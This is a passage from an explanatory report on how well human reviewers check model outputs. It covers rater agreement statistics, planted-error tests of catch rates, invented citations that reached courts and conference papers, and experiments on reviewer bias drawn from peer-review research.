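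An earlier study used the same five qualities to rate a more varied set of stories, some by people and some by much weaker models. The ICC for the average of five readers was 0.60 in that study and about 0.27 for the new stories. For a single reader, the figures are about 0.23 and 0.07. The new stories were closer in quality, which lowers agreement, as it did for the NIH applications that had all won funding.

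### Why raters disagree

Vague instructions are the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) had two people check material for a test of whether assistants set a user's preference aside when they should. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. The two people agreed 99.25% of the time on whether the preference should guide the reply in each situation, with a kappa of 0.985. When they were asked which of four replies were acceptable for the same material, they agreed on 87.7% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.73, and chose exactly the same set only 62% of the time.

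Splitting a broad question into narrower ones can also raise agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When they rated helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. In paid pilots for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), annotators struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so in the final version Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen asked only whether each reply was reasonable.

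To find out whether unclear instructions are causing disagreement, an organiser can clarify them and have the same raters judge a new batch separately. The new batch matters because raters may agree on items just because they have discussed them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had talked over, but they may have come to share a standard or just given way to one another.

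Ties are a milder problem. A rater who calls two answers equal and one who slightly prefers the first may have almost the same opinion of them, so it helps to count these cases separately from opposite choices. Forbidding ties does not solve the problem, because raters with no preference then have to guess, as some of the story readers may have done. Anthropic asked workers how strong each preference was and discarded the weakest ones. Discarding them probably raises agreement but leaves fewer close calls in the data.

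Raters may also see the same strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* gives this as the likely reason readers disagreed about stories. A statistical model of each reader's choices showed that some relied mostly on engagement and authenticity, while others gave weight to nearly every quality. Readers' comments also showed different priorities, with some valuing a clear narrative over emotional immediacy and others the reverse.

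However, the readers also barely agreed on the separate qualities, where alpha ranged from 0.02 for narrative complexity to 0.19 for empathy. Different weights therefore cannot be the main cause of the disagreement, because readers who differed only in their weights would have agreed on which story showed more empathy or authenticity. The readers may have understood the qualities differently, or the stories may have been too similar to separate. Any project can run this check by having raters score each criterion before giving an overall verdict.

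Cultural differences show up most clearly on questions about values. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of 9,738 model answers to culturally sensitive questions in Arabic. Three native speakers, usually from different regions, rated how appropriate each answer was on a scale of 1 to 5. The ICC was 0.58. Alpha was lowest on politics (0.47) and gender (0.46). Each of the 50 most disputed answers received both a 1 and a 5, most often because one rater wanted the answer to take an explicit Arab-Islamic position and another wanted a balanced account.

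These raters all came from Arab countries, so they disagreed despite sharing a language and, broadly, a culture. To test whether background explains a disagreement, an organiser can compare agreement within each group with agreement between groups. If people from the same region disagree as often as people from different regions, the difference is personal or the question is unclear.

Carelessness is harder to recognise, because a careless rater and one with unusual standards both disagree with everyone else. Items with an obvious answer help tell them apart. Subasic and colleagues mixed in random replies and rephrased versions of a professional writer's reply. Annotators gave the random replies the lowest marks and the rephrased ones the highest, and agreed most on these two kinds, so they were evidently reading the replies.

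The evidence that the story readers were careful is weaker. They spent a reasonable time on each pair. All seven agreed on three of the 60 pairs, which is only slightly more than chance, since seven people tossing coins would all agree on about one pair in 64. For six of the seven, the overall choice closely followed their choice on at least one quality. Random clicking would not produce that pattern, but a reader who quickly took a liking to one story and favoured it on every question would.

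Dropping a rater only for disagreeing is risky. It nearly always raises agreement, whether or not the rater was wrong.

### Written reasons and repeat ratings

Researchers can separate mistakes from differences of opinion when raters explain their ratings in writing. Altinisik and colleagues required a reason for every rating, and the reasons averaged 46 words. Among the most disputed answers, they counted a rating as an error only if the rater's reason didn't support it. Few ratings were errors by that test, and in almost all cases the rater who gave a 1 and the rater who gave a 5 had both argued coherently.

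Raters' reasons can also show where a marking scheme is ambiguous. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians applied the same criteria to the same medical answers. Some of the hardest cases were answers that sounded plausible but only implied when to seek emergency care or what limits applied to a medication. One physician may give credit for implied advice while another requires it to be explicit. A one-sentence explanation from each would reveal this difference, and a line in the instructions could then specify whether implied advice earns credit.

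People's accounts of their own standards are not fully reliable. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of nine experts who had scored AI-written business proposals. The researchers tried to make a small language model imitate each expert, first using only the expert's background and then adding the expert's stated criteria. Adding the criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. The technique or the model's size may be partly to blame, but the researchers also suspect that the experts relied on knowledge they could not put into words, or had rationalised their scores afterwards. It is therefore safer to rely on reasons written at the time of the verdict than on a questionnaire some weeks later.

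Repeat ratings measure occasion noise, the variation in one rater's scores for the same item at different times. When Lin and colleagues asked experts to score some proposals again after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, but none had changed by more than one point. The number of scores may have been very small, since all the shares they report are multiples of one eighth. If the pattern holds more widely, a one-point difference between two experts on such a scale needs no special explanation, because a single expert's scores can differ by as much.

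Repeat ratings and written reasons work best together. If a rater reverses many verdicts on a second look, the likely causes are haste, close calls or a rating scale with too many points. If the rater's verdicts stay the same but differ from a colleague's, the written reasons can show why.

### How the figures compare with peer review

Raw percentages are misleading for comparing the two fields because the agreement expected by chance differs. The GDPval experts agreed 71% of the time and the 2014 NeurIPS committees 74%. The experts were choosing between two pieces of work, so they would agree about 50% of the time by chance if they always picked a winner. The committees rejected most papers, so they would agree 61% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is higher for the experts, at about 0.42 compared with about 0.33 for the committees.

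The table includes only figures that use the same statistic. The ICCs are for a single rater.

| Statistic | Peer review | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.17 (journal referees, average of many studies); 0.33 and 0.34 (NeurIPS committees) | about 0.36 (HealthBench physicians); 0.33 (replies in conversations) |
| ICC | 0.34 (journals); 0.26 (Austrian grants); 0.18 to 0.29 (Norwegian grants) | 0.58 (answers in Arabic); about 0.97 (simple answers from GPT-2) |
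| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.08 (NIH applications) | 0.07 (short stories) |

HealthBench and NeurIPS are the most comparable pair. Both involve a yes-or-no verdict, and the split is similar, with physicians passing 77% of answers and the 2014 committees rejecting 74% of papers. Comparing their kappas therefore avoids most of the distortion that different splits can cause. Each NeurIPS verdict came from a group that had discussed the paper, while the physicians judged individually, and single referees would probably agree less than the committees did. But the physicians had a much narrower question to answer, which probably made agreement easier.

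The kappa of 0.33 for replies in conversations comes from Subasic and colleagues. Five annotators rated each reply's content on a five-point scale and its style on three levels, and judged whether it was reasonable, yes or no. Ordinary kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as a complete disagreement, so this figure probably understates how similar the annotators' views were.

The ICC of 0.58 for the Arabic answers seems to be for a single rater, since a weighted kappa that is normally close to the single-rater ICC was 0.54. This ICC is well above the figures for journals and grants. The raters had a detailed rubric and examples, and judged six models of very different quality. The two lowest alphas come from studies where all the items were of similar quality.

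Several other figures have no counterpart in peer review. The alpha of 0.47 for pairs of answers reflects an unusual set of labels, and the 0.996 for GPT-2's answers is for ratings averaged over nine people. The share of business scores within ten percentage points of each other depends on how widely the scores are spread, a weakness it shares with the small deviations among European grant reviewers.

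Where the figures are comparable, people who rate model outputs agree about as well as scientific referees when the question calls for broad judgement, and much better when the question is narrow or the outputs differ greatly in quality. Agreement also varies far more among raters of model outputs than it differs between the two fields. Peer reviewers nearly always answer some version of the same broad question, whether the work is good enough, while raters of model outputs may be checking a number or judging a story. An organisation therefore learns little about its own reviewers from an average for either field, and has to measure their agreement on its own outputs and question.

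### What to do when agreement is low

The first step is to read a sample of the disagreements along with the raters' reasons. Missed errors lower the catch rate, and rewording the question won't help raters catch them.

If the raters understood the question differently, the organiser should rewrite it, for example by splitting it into parts, reducing the number of points on the scale, or stating whether an implied warning counts. Rewriting is usually the easiest remedy, but it can raise agreement by leaving out important faults. Raters would agree almost perfectly on whether a reply is under 200 words, but their answers wouldn't show whether it is safe. The near-perfect agreement in *MKA* came from similarly objective checks, which are better suited to spreadsheets than to advice for patients. After each rewrite, someone should confirm that the new question still covers the faults that matter.

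Changing reviewers makes sense when the problem is particular people or a lack of knowledge. Raters who fail items with obvious answers, or who reverse their own verdicts far more often than others, need training or reassignment. Specialised material may need specialists. James gives legal text as an example, and adds that examples and feedback make novices more consistent.

Careful raters who are given a clear question sometimes still disagree for good reasons. That disagreement is worth keeping, and developers can do so by recording the split in the training data instead of a single winner. If three of five raters prefer answer A, the formula that links rewards to choices puts A's reward about 0.4 above B's. If developers record only that A won, training will push the two rewards much further apart, as though nobody had preferred B.

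A final check has to settle disagreements between reviewers, because each draft either goes out or doesn't. The organisation has to decide in advance whose standard applies, such as the standard of the patients who will read the replies, and name someone to decide on drafts that reviewers still disagree about. If it records those drafts and the reasons on both sides, it can use them as examples for the next version of the instructions.

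## Testing how many errors reviewers catch

Reviewers can agree and still all miss the same errors. To measure how many they miss, an organiser can plant errors in the outputs and count how many the reviewers find.

### How to plant errors

The organiser starts with thoroughly checked outputs, copies some of them, and puts one known error into each copy. The errors should be of several kinds and resemble those the model makes, such as a wrong dose, a missing warning, an event that never happened or a source that does not support the claim. Complaints and past incidents are good sources of examples, but they include only faults that somebody eventually noticed.

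*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a similar procedure for testing how well an AI system judges chemistry experiments, and most of it also suits human reviewers. Each faulty case should differ from a verified one in a single fact, because a change in tone or length could also explain a different verdict. This is hard to do, and in three of the five faulty cases in Lavinda's own pilot, the wording also changed in some other way.

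Lavinda also tests the verified cases, to see whether the judge reports problems that aren't there. Without these cases, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Noticing an error and correcting it need separate scores. In the pilot, the AI system recognised a mistake in the units but kept a conclusion that depended on it. A physician could notice that a dose looks wrong and replace it with another wrong dose.

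Test items should go into the normal queue with nothing that identifies them as tests. Telling reviewers that tests take place is fair, as long as they don't know which items are tests. The same reviewer should not see an output both with and without its planted error, because the difference would reveal the error. Someone later in the process must remove every planted error before the output reaches a patient or customer.

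Planted errors should be rare, since someone who finds a fault in every fifth draft will probably read the rest more suspiciously than someone who finds one a month. But the rarer the errors, the longer the test takes. With one planted error in every 50 drafts, a reviewer who handles 150 drafts a day needs about 17 working days to see 50 errors. If the reviewer catches 17 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 22% to 48%. Even a reviewer who catches all 50 could be missing up to 6% of such errors.

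Each kind of error needs its own catch rate. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of wrong doses and 20% of missing warnings. A test with equal numbers of each will give a catch rate of 50%. But if 90% of the errors the model makes in actual use are missing warnings and the rest are wrong doses, the same reviewers will catch only 26% of its errors. Separate rates also let the organisation recalculate the overall catch rate when a new model makes a different mix of errors.

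The organiser has to decide in advance what counts as a catch. A reviewer might stop a draft because it is curt, without noticing that it gives the wrong dose. That keeps the faulty draft from going out, but the reviewer would probably approve the same dose in a friendlier draft. The organiser should therefore record both whether the reviewer stopped the draft and whether they identified the error.

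### Errors planted in scientific papers

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomised 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, to face-to-face training, a self-taught training package or no training. During the study, they sent every reviewer the same three papers, having inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study.

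| Paper | When reviewers received it | Major errors found, on average | Share of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before training | 2.58 | 29% |
| 2 | Two to three months after training | 2.71 | 30% |
| 3 | About six months after training | 3.0 | 33% |

In all three papers, reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error. A clinical trial assigns patients to treatments by chance so that the groups are comparable, and a biased method of assignment can invalidate the result. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified this error, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context, perhaps because spotting them requires knowledge from outside the paper.

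Reviewers also varied considerably. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of scientific publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of errors caught in the first paper. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4. Underlying catch rates that typically ranged from about 13% to 44% would explain the extra spread.

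These percentages are shares of errors caught, whereas the catch rate of a final check is the share of faulty outputs caught. Untrained reviewers of the second paper found an average of 2.13 of its nine major errors, yet 76% of them recommended rejecting it. They had nine chances to find a reason for rejection, while someone reviewing a reply with one wrong dose has only one.

Training helped reviewers only slightly and briefly. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, an earlier report on the same trial, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) found that the two trained groups caught 3.14 and 2.96 major errors in the second paper. That was about one more than the untrained group caught, but the trained reviewers still missed about six. By the third paper, the benefit had disappeared.

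Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejecting the second paper, at 92% and 84%. The paper deserved rejection, but all three papers in the trial were faulty. Without a few sound papers for comparison, the trial cannot show whether training made reviewers better at recognising bad papers or simply harsher.

Other research also finds little benefit from training reviewers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers, including the *BMJ* trial, and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection, and that emails reminding reviewers to use a checklist probably do little to make papers more complete.

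A checklist may work better when the reviewer has to fill it in. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that junior researchers trained with an online checklist tool detected poorly reported clinical trials more accurately than journals' usual process did. The researchers had the narrow task of judging whether a paper reported what it should.

Two earlier experiments, both from 1998, gave similar results to the *BMJ* trial. Fiona Godlee and two colleagues put eight errors into a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who responded found two errors on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. One group of reviewers did not know they were in a study, and the researchers found no significant differences between the groups.

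William Baxt and colleagues sent an emergency medicine journal's reviewers a fictitious drug trial report containing ten major errors. The reviewers found about a third of the errors, and 68% missed that the results did not support the conclusions. In related work with a fictitious manuscript, reviewers rated highly by editors reported twice as many flaws as those rated poorly. But how often reviewers recommended acceptance poorly predicted their ability to find flaws. An organisation therefore can't identify its best checkers by who rejects the most drafts.

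Reviewers seem to miss real errors at least as often as planted ones, even though planted errors might be unusually hard to find. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real clinical trials. Some of those deficiencies may have been too minor to mention.

### Errors in drafts for patients

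The closest equivalent for model outputs is a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians missed two thirds of these on average, and only one dealt with all four.

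Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not flag urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. At most 7 of the 20 physicians (35%) caught any given error. They did poorly both on the misspelling, which was visible on the page, and on the two missed emergencies, which were omissions.

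Only 35% to 45% of the 20 physicians sent each faulty draft without edits, but at least 65% missed each error. At least four physicians therefore edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. An organisation that treats edits as proof of careful reading would overestimate how well its check works.

After the exercise, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use, even though 95% had just sent at least one reply with an error. Reviewers' confidence in a model is therefore poor evidence that its outputs are safe or that the reviewers are catching its mistakes.

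The physician who fixed all four errors may have been lucky rather than more skilled than the rest. If each of the 20 physicians had a one-in-three chance of fixing each error, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one would fix all four. An organisation would need to test each person on far more than four errors to find out who is reliable.

### Is the similarity a coincidence?

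*BMJ* reviewers found about 30% of the planted errors, and the physicians corrected about 33%. The close match is probably a coincidence. A catch rate of 7 in 20 physicians for one error has a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 57%. Four errors are also too few to represent everything that can go wrong in a reply, and different ones could easily have produced a different average. In the emergency department study of AI-written discharge notes, for example, five of six physicians removed an invented splint and dressing.

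The tasks were also very different. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial had to find flaws in a study's method, and *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that they spent nearly two hours on each paper. The physicians had to fix a draft while handling routine messages.

It is also unclear whether physicians would do better or worse in daily work. They may have been less careful in the study because no patient was waiting for the reply. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which may have kept them more alert than they would be when using a better model that made fewer errors. All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the study cannot show how many would have missed the diabetic emergency when writing the reply themselves.

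The medical reviewers in four studies and the physicians in this one worked on different texts, but all found between a fifth and a third of the errors. The rates may be similar because all the reviewers received a finished, plausible text and had to decide for themselves what to check. Or it may be that researchers tend to choose errors that are neither obvious nor nearly impossible to find, which would keep catch rates from being very high or very low. It is unclear which explanation is right, and an organisation cannot assume that its own reviewers would catch a third of errors. The studies do show that qualified people can easily miss most of the errors in a text they read and approve.

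### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Planting errors tests how well reviewers catch them, but it doesn't measure how many real errors remain in a particular document. Comparing the errors found by two independent reviewers can give a rough estimate of that number. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

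Suppose reviewer A finds 12 errors in a long report and reviewer B finds 10, and six of these are the same. B found six of A's 12 errors, or half. If B is equally good at finding the errors that A missed, B's 10 errors must be half of all the errors in the report, so there are about 20. In general, if A finds $n_A$ errors, B finds $n_B$ and they have $m$ in common,

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

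Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so they missed about four.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in how many errors both reviewers found. If both had found the same five errors, the estimated total would be 24 and they would have missed seven. If they had shared seven, the total would be about 17 and they would have missed two. The method is therefore better for deciding whether a document needs another reading than for reporting an exact number of errors.

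A more serious problem is that some errors are hard for everyone to find. The calculation assumes that B is as likely to find an error A missed as one A caught. The *BMJ* trial shows that this is unrealistic, because reviewers were much better at finding biased randomisation than errors about a study's context. If both reviewers catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, they will find many of the same errors, and the estimate will be too low.

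Suppose a document contains 20 easy errors and 20 hard ones. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding any easy error and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, the results would be:

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the document | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Each reviewer finds | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Both reviewers find | 12.8 | 0.2 | 13 |
| At least one reviewer finds | 19.2 | 3.8 | 23 |
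| Neither reviewer finds | 0.8 | 16.2 | 17 |

The formula gives 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25 errors. The organiser would conclude that the reviewers had missed two errors when they had missed 17. The reviewers never spoke to each other or copied each other's work, but they still tend to miss the same errors because those errors are hard for both of them to spot.

Estimating the easy and hard errors separately would solve the problem in principle, since the formula gives 20 for each column. In practice, the reviewers would rarely catch even one of the same hard errors, and the formula divides by zero when they don't.

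Discussion between the reviewers also makes the estimate too low, because it increases the number of errors they both report. The estimate will be too high if one reviewer looks mainly at the statistics and the other at the clinical advice, because they will find few of the same errors even if they miss very little between them. False alarms inflate the estimate too, so someone has to confirm that each reported error is real before counting it.

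The organiser can test the method itself by planting a few errors in the document. If ten are planted, the organiser can apply the formula to those ten alone and see how close the estimate is to ten. An estimate of six would mean that the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, and that the estimate for the document's real errors is probably too low as well.

### Invented citations in court

Failures in real use show which errors get past reviewers. Invented citations are especially useful evidence because anyone can check whether a cited work exists. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and a language model can make up one that looks genuine. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes how a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented.

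Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on content made up by AI. It also includes a few decisions in which the use of AI was unconfirmed. The database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represented themselves and so had no professional to check their filings. According to Hicks, more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

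Some judges also missed invented cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes a case in which neither the lawyer who filed the citations nor the trial court noticed that they were invented. The court relied on them in its order, which a higher court later vacated. *Payne v. State*, which the Supreme Court of Georgia decided in May 2026, fits this description. Charlotin's entry for *Payne* lists two invented and two misrepresented cases, and says that both the prosecutor and the judge used AI-generated material. In April 2026 a court in Québec annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

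The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks the total is small, all things considered.

The fall may be smaller than it looks. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But the database contained only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin evidently kept finding older cases, so the figures for recent quarters may rise too.

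Other errors may also be replacing invented cases. Hicks warns that AI-written briefs can cite a real case for a point it does not make, rely on a decision that a court has set aside, or concede something the client did not need to. Looking up the citation would not reveal any of these mistakes, and courts may not notice all of them.

### Invented references in accepted papers

Peer reviewers have let through invented references at leading conferences. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-generated text, scanned 4,841 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, and its staff confirmed 100 invented references in 53 of them. Three to five reviewers had read each of those papers, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026).

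*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all the papers from three language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. It found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. These are minimum figures, because it checked only references that mentioned those conferences or a large preprint server.

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covered eight conferences on AI and computer security from 2020 to 2025. Its software flagged 2,530 references. A team of 16 people spent about a month checking them by hand and confirmed that 739 were invalid.

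*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports a much higher rate. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two references that were probably invented.

Biomedical journals have a lower rate, but it is rising. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a study of PubMed, a large index of medical research. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a paper that did not exist, compared with one in 277 in 2026.

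| Source of the count | Papers covered | Share with invented references |
|---|---|---|
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | NeurIPS, 2025 | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | about 5% (at least two per paper) |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 2.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | 1.6% |
| Retraction Watch | PubMed, first seven weeks of 2026 | 0.4% |

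The first two rows both include NeurIPS 2025, yet the second rate is over four times the first, even though a paper needs two invented references to count towards it. Different definitions probably explain part of this gap. Russinovich and colleagues also count references to real papers if the author list is substantially wrong, and they describe the references they found as likely inventions.

Manual checking greatly affects these counts. Only 29% of the references that Xu and colleagues' software flagged were invalid. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, manual checks confirmed just 30 of 464 candidates. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested 18 automatic checkers and found that on average they wrongly flagged 32% of genuine references from NeurIPS papers, but only 9% of those from CVPR, a computer vision conference. A purely automatic count could therefore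 exaggerate the problem several times over and make one conference look worse than another when it isn't.

Not every bad reference comes from a language model. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024, a period that began well before ChatGPT existed. Sakai and colleagues note that authors may unknowingly copy false references from search engines or reference managers.

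### What a count of failures cannot show

None of these counts gives a catch rate, because they leave out the invented citations that reviewers stopped. The number of known failures depends on four things:

$$\text{known failures} = N \times p \times (1-c) \times s$$

Here $N$ is the number of outputs that people reviewed, $p$ is the share that were faulty, $c$ is the catch rate, and $s$ is the share of released faults that someone later discovered. Even if people discover every released fault, 100 failures could mean that reviewers caught 99% of 10,000 faulty outputs or 20% of 125. Likewise, the number of court cases can fall because models invent fewer citations, because lawyers check more carefully, or because judges and opponents notice fewer of the fakes.

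A count of the errors that got through also doesn't show whether reviewers looked for them. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 valid responses, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. An invented reference that gets through is therefore weak evidence of how well the same people would find a flaw in an experiment, which they do regard as their job.

An organisation can learn more from its own failures if its reviewers also record every fault they correct. If they record 80 in a year and 20 more are found after release, the reviewers caught at most 80% of the faults, and less if some released faults remain undiscovered.

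## Finding and reducing reviewer bias

Planted errors show how many faults reviewers miss, but not why. Some misses are random, such as when a reviewer skips a line they would have caught the day before. Others come from *bias*, which is error in a consistent direction. If a reviewer regularly scores long answers too high, those mistakes don't cancel out over many answers.

Reviewers who share a bias agree more. Take the invented reviewers from earlier, who had an ICC of 0.33 because the variance between items was 1 and the variance from reviewers and noise was 2. Suppose they all start to reward length, which is unrelated to quality, and this adds 1 to the variance between items. The ICC rises to 0.50, but the correlation between one reviewer's scores and the items' real quality falls from 0.58 to 0.50. An organiser who tracked only agreement would conclude that the reviewers had improved.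 Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, mention a standard argument that peer reviewers who can see authors' names should agree slightly more, because they tend to share a preference for famous authors.

### Changing one feature at random

Existing verdicts rarely show whether reviewers are biased. If long answers get higher scores, reviewers may favor length, or the long answers may be better. Comparisons over time can be just as ambiguous. Tomkins and colleagues describe how the journal *Behavioral Ecology* began hiding authors' names in 2001 and then published more papers with women as first authors. Critics replied that comparable journals that had not hidden names saw the same increase.

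An experiment can show whether an irrelevant feature, such as tone, sways reviewers. The organiser makes two versions of an output that differ only in that feature, randomly assigns each reviewer one version, and compares the verdicts. No reviewer should see both versions or know which feature is being tested. Someone also has to check that the content is the same in both. Changing "take 50 mg" to "you could perhaps take 50 mg", for example, alters the advice as well as the tone.

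The test needs faulty outputs as well as sound ones. Suppose reviewers stop 10% of sound drafts written in a hesitant tone and 5% of those written in a confident one. Suppose they also stop 50% of faulty drafts in the hesitant tone and 25% in the confident one. The confident tone halves both the false alarms and the catch rate, but a test with only sound drafts would show just the drop in false alarms, which would make the confident tone seem helpful.

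Small biases take many more verdicts to detect than large ones. An organiser needs about 55 independent verdicts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rejection rate from 48% to 23%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes nearly 400 per version.

### Famous authors

Tomkins and colleagues chaired the programme of WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, and randomly split its reviewers into two groups. The first group saw the authors' names and institutions, and the second did not. Most of the 500 papers got two reviews from each group. The researchers used the second group's scores as a measure of each paper's quality.

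When reviewers saw the names on papers of equal quality, a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive verdict by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. A paper with a 30% chance of a positive verdict would therefore have a 41% chance with a famous author, 40% with a top university and 47% with a top company. Papers with a female author had lower odds (a multiplier of 0.78). That result was not statistically significant by itself, but it became significant when Tomkins and colleagues pooled it with earlier experiments.

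The two groups' average scores hardly differed. Names changed which papers reviewers favoured without making them more generous overall, so an organisation that watches only its approval rate would miss this kind of bias.

Reviewers at WSDM bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw names bid more for papers from top institutions, so part of the effect may come from who reviewed which paper. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using a single paper, written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same institute. A finance journal's editor invited more than 3,300 people to review it. The main comparison uses 313 reports from people whose invitations named no author and whose copies of the manuscript named only Smith, only Inoua or neither.

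| Author named on the manuscript | Reviewers who recommended rejection | Reviewers who recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| Nobody | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

An older and more notorious experiment, which Tomkins and colleagues also describe, is weaker evidence. Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and obscure institutions. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names, and peer review is so inconsistent that journals might have rejected many of those too.

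Other experiments have found much smaller effects. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists to rate abstracts while varying the authors' country and university, and found little difference. In the experiment in *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, reviewers rated an abstract's relevance 4.5 points higher out of 100 when it seemed to come from a rich country, and its evidence 1.35 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. A university's name on an abstract probably impresses people less than a Nobel laureate's name on a full paper. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments are few, often cover one journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions. The size of a bias in one setting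 is therefore a poor guide to its size in another.

### Conclusions that reviewers like

For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent 75 reviewers for a behaviourist psychology journal an invented study of whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop, an effect behaviourists strongly denied. All the reviewers read the same introduction and methods. One group saw results that supported the behaviourist view, and another saw the same curves with two labels swapped, so that they contradicted it. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the methods 4.2 on average when the results supported the behaviourist view and 2.4 when they contradicted it.

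Mahoney's manuscript also contained an accidental error, an impossible number of children in the experiment. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who were shown results they welcomed pointed it out, compared with 10 of the 14 who were shown unwelcome results. Reviewers seem to look harder for faults when they dislike the conclusion. The groups were small, but the result is important for a final check because it measures how often reviewers caught an error.

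*Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes a larger experiment that found a similar pattern. 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each read one of two versions of a clinical trial, which differed only in whether the treatment worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no effect and gave its methods lower marks.

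People also favour verdicts that suit them. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, had authors at NeurIPS rate the reviews of their own papers. They then selected 418 pairs of reviews, each with one favourable and one unfavourable review rated by the same author. The two reviews were similar in length, and people who had not written the paper rated them about equally good. Authors rated the unfavourable reviews 1.4 points lower on a seven-point scale. A team is therefore a poor judge of reviewers who keep blocking its drafts.

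### Discussion and first scores

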